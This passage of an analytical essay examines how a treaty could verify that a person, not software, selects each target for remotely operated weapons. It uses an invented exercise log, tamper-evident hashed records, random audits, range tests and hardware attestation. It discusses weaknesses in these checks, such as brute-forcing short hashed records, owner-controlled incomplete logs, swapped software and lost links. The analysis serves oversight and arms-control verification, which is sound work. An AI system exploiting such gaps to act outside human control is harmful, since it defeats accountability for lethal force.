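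To show that a person determined the specific target, as paragraph 25 of the UN text requires for its exclusion, the record would need more than the message formats now in use usually carry:

- the frame on the screen when the operator acted, and any boxes drawn on it
- the confidence threshold, the class filter and the hash of the software version
- the position and time of the click
- the resulting seed, and which part of the program supplied it
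- every loss and re-acquisition of the target, with the frames before and after

The invented record below shows how an auditor might use these entries. It reuses the control-room picture, but here the camera is on a remotely operated weapon in an exercise and the white car is an empty target vehicle. Times are in seconds from the start of the recording, which runs at 25 frames a second.

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
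|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Console | Task: the white car. Threshold 0.5, cars only, hash of the software version |
| 12.00 | Console | Frame 300 on screen, with boxes round the white car (412–508) and the grey car (560–652) |
| 12.00 | Console | Operator clicks at (460, 262) |
| 12.04 | Weapon | Tracker starts from the seed 412–508, supplied by the click command |
| 14.00 | Weapon | Frame 350: track lost behind a lorry |
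| 15.00 | Weapon | Frame 375: target re-acquired at 637–733 |
| 16.80 | Console | Frame 420: operator clicks on the tracked car again |
| 21.50 | Console | Operator gives the command to engage, and the glass box stores the identifier |
| 21.90 | Weapon | Glass box stores the time of the engagement |

The operator clicked inside one of two boxes, and that box became the seed. The choice also fits the task. The software then selected an object by itself when it re-acquired the car at 15.00, so the second click matters more than the first. Without the second click, an auditor would have to compare the pictures from frames 350 and 375 to check that it was the same car. The command came 0.4 seconds before the engagement, as it should.

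If the tracker had started from that seed at 11.60, the software would have chosen the car before the operator clicked, and the click would at most have been an approval. For a tracker that follows every car in view, the record would need the time of selection rather than the time tracking started.

### Which arrangements the record could distinguish

If the entries are truthful and complete, the record can show which of the six ways of dividing the choice between person and software was used. It shows much less about how carefully the person chose.

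| Arrangement | What the record would contain | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Free click | A click and a seed built around it | Whether the operator meant that object or a part of it |
| Snapped click | A click and a detector box, sometimes some distance apart | Whether the operator noticed the difference |
| Choice among boxes | Several boxes and a click on one | Whether the operator compared them |
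| Approval of one box | One proposed box, then a button press | Whether the operator would have refused another box |
| Time to veto | A track that starts without a command, and a time limit | Whether the operator agreed or simply did nothing |
| No human step | A track that starts without a command or a time limit | How the people who set the threshold and filter expected it to behave |

Gubrud and Altmann's video of the operator's hands would show that somebody pressed the button to approve a proposed target, but not what that person was thinking. They admit that it is difficult to prove even that a particular person gave a command.

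Many records might show a habit of careless approval. If an operator normally refused one proposal in twenty, the chance of 200 approvals in a row would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. But a careful operator could also approve 200 in a row if the detector almost never proposed a bad target. Armed forces could learn more by including known errors in training sessions, much as Holbrook and Kahn did in their experiments, and recording how many the crews refused. The results would still not establish what happened in a particular attack.

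Gubrud and Altmann propose a stricter test than checking for a button press. They want the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or processed data. An auditor could apply part of this test by viewing the recorded picture without the software's boxes and judging whether a person could have recognised the target from it.

### Secrecy, lost links and a million drones

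Armed forces might object that the scheme exposes their secrets. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, replies that inspectors would be checking for human control of each attack, so they would not need to read the weapon's software. States would keep their own records, and the treaty organisation would hold only hashes until it opened an inquiry or carried out a random check. Only the glass boxes would need open code, which fits Turkey's position that the UN text should not oblige states to share source code.

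A hash doesn't protect a very short record, however. If the record held only the position of a click on a 1,280 by 720 pixel screen, there would be 921,600 possibilities, and a computer could quickly hash them all and find the match. A full record with video has far too many possible values for this, and adding a long random number before hashing would protect even a short record.

Lost radio links are a more serious problem. In the 2013 scheme, the console sends its identifier to the weapon immediately after the engagement, and the identifier's arrival shows that the two were in contact. If the link fails between the operator's click and the attack, the identifier never arrives, just as if the software had chosen the target.

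The console could fix part of this by sealing each click as it happens and sending its identifier to the weapon while the link still works. In the worked record, a link that failed at 18 seconds would leave two sealed clicks. The console could not record any re-acquisition after that, so evidence of it would be lost if the weapon was lost. Treaty negotiators would also have to decide whether a click is enough. Gubrud and Altmann want a human to decide on the engagement as well as the target, so a drone that attacked after losing its link might break their rule even if it hit the right car.

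Kallenborn reports that Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones. Storing the evidence for a million attacks would not be difficult. A 32-byte hash and an 8-byte time for each attack would take up 40 megabytes in total. Two 30-second videos of each attack, at 5 megabits a second, would need about 38 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks.

Nobody could watch a million recordings, but random checks need far fewer. If a share f of the records shows violations, the chance that k randomly chosen records include at least one is

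1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the records contain violations, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% do, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The calculation assumes that an auditor would recognise a violation and that every attack left a record.

### Records that the owner controls

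The second assumption is harder to justify, because the state under suspicion keeps the records. A hash, like any tamper protection, can't prove that a record was true when the glass box sealed it, or that no other records are missing.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in logging the actions of AI agents. It describes logs in which each entry includes a code calculated from the earlier ones, so that altering one entry invalidates those that follow. It also suggests using public transparency services like those that already log website certificates. If a state removed the 57th of 100 attacks from such a log, the code in the 58th entry would no longer match, but the log would not reveal an attack that was never recorded.

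*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) recommends that outsiders verify exported records with an independent tool, without using the vendor's systems. It warns that a set of records can be incomplete even if every record passes the check, and reports that the system it describes once had this fault. It also acknowledges that the organisation running the system controls the equipment that signs the records.

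Gubrud and Altmann propose registering every remotely operated weapon and putting a glass box on each one, so that the weapon's data must match the console's. Evidence outside the owner's control would also help. If investigators recovered a drone without a glass box, or found the remains of an attack for which the treaty organisation held no identifier, they would have reason to suspect that the state was not recording everything.

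Kallenborn suggests looking at reaction speed, the number of drones in use at once, and captured drones. None of these is conclusive, because drones on pre-programmed routes can look like a swarm making its own decisions, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Kallenborn regards the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone can't operate autonomously. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, because an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. His caution seems right for a light detector and tracker, which need little computing power.

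Suspicion also has to lead to an audit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another, but no member has ever done so. With random checks, one government would not need to accuse another. Altmann says that cheating and countermeasures still need systematic study, and he suggests starting with simulations of the boxes and their communications.

### Running the weapon without an operator

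Inspectors could also test a weapon without relying on its records. They might take it to a range and disconnect the console. They would need to restart the weapon, so that it does not re-acquire an earlier target, and check that it holds no stored command and that nobody is sending it one. They could then put target vehicles in view and see whether the software starts to track one. If it does, the weapon can select a target by itself.

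If the weapon does nothing, the testers learn much less. The auto-lock flag may be off, the class filter may exclude the vehicles on the range, or the light may be too poor for any candidate to clear the threshold. The selection software may also run on a ground computer that the testers have disconnected.

Suppose, as an invented figure, that such a test would trigger the automatic mode in 40% of the weapons that have one. An inspector who initially put the probability of an automatic mode at 50% would lower it only to about 38% after seeing no lock. Twenty independent tests without a lock would make an automatic mode very unlikely, but twenty runs with the same settings are not independent, because if the flag is off, every run fails for the same reason. The tests become more useful when inspectors can change the settings, which still requires access to the software.

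A state could instead demonstrate that an operator's click starts a track, but this would not show that a click is the only way to start one.

### Comparing missiles and neutron detectors

Arms control has solved a similar problem when the difference between two weapons was physical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the single-warhead SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without opening the missile.

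The measurement could tell the two missiles apart because their warheads differed. A weapon that always needs a click and one that can select a target by itself may have identical hardware. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI systems have no comparable test. Designers could make a partial one possible, for instance by not connecting the computer that runs the detector to the one that starts the track, a physical separation that Mittelsteadt calls air-gapping. Inspectors could confirm that a wire is missing more easily than that a software function is missing, but many small drones run everything on one computer.

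Inspectors also have to trust their own instruments. Under New START, which limited US and Russian deployed nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026, inspectors used neutron detectors mainly to confirm that certain objects contained no nuclear material. Vavrek and colleagues explain that inspectors checked the detectors largely by confirming that they responded to a radioactive calibration source, with little or no testing for software tampering. A detector with altered software could therefore have passed if the software behaved normally during the check.

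The treaty allowed this for a simple instrument that only counted neutrons. The host country could examine the equipment beforehand, and partly dismantle it for up to eight hours with an inspector present, to make sure it did not collect secrets. The host then stored the equipment between inspections.

The same problem would be harder with glass boxes, because they would stay on the owner's consoles and weapons for years. Feeding a box a known record and checking the hash would reveal a broken box, but this would be another functional test. Because the design is open, inspectors could at least compare a randomly chosen box with the published hardware and software.

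### Attested software

Several recent proposals try to use hardware to show outsiders which software is running. In remote attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement of which software it is running, and an outsider checks the signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, already has keys built in at manufacture, a start-up process that checks its firmware, and remote attestation. Using hardware to enforce rules remotely is much less mature, and the paper cites an assessment that calls it "highly speculative".

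For a tracking program, attestation could link each attack record to a version of the software that inspectors had read. This would address Altmann's worry that an owner could replace a clean program soon after an inspection. Mittelsteadt's version is a device that periodically hashes the weapon's code and broadcasts the hash to an observer. Broadcasting would be awkward for a weapon that has to stay hidden, so armed forces would probably prefer to store the hash and release it later, as in Altmann's scheme.

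*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies the idea to drones. It describes a second processor, beside the AI chip, that provides reports about the chip that others can verify. States could use it to show that their drones require a human in the loop. A state could stop cooperating at any moment if the processor only verified, so the commitment would be stronger if the processor also enforced the rule by preventing the chip from working without an operator.

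Aarne and Petrie call this use quite speculative. They don't know how to translate arms control commitments into rules that a chip can check, or how to stop an owner from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war begins. Other states would also have to confirm that the chip is installed without learning too much about the rest of the weapon. For a click, one rule that seems fairly simple is that the tracker may accept a seed only from an approved console. Because a program on that console could send the seed, inspectors would need to attest the console too, and would still need the video or some other evidence that a person was using it.

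The political obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices such as weapons "faces severe political challenges".
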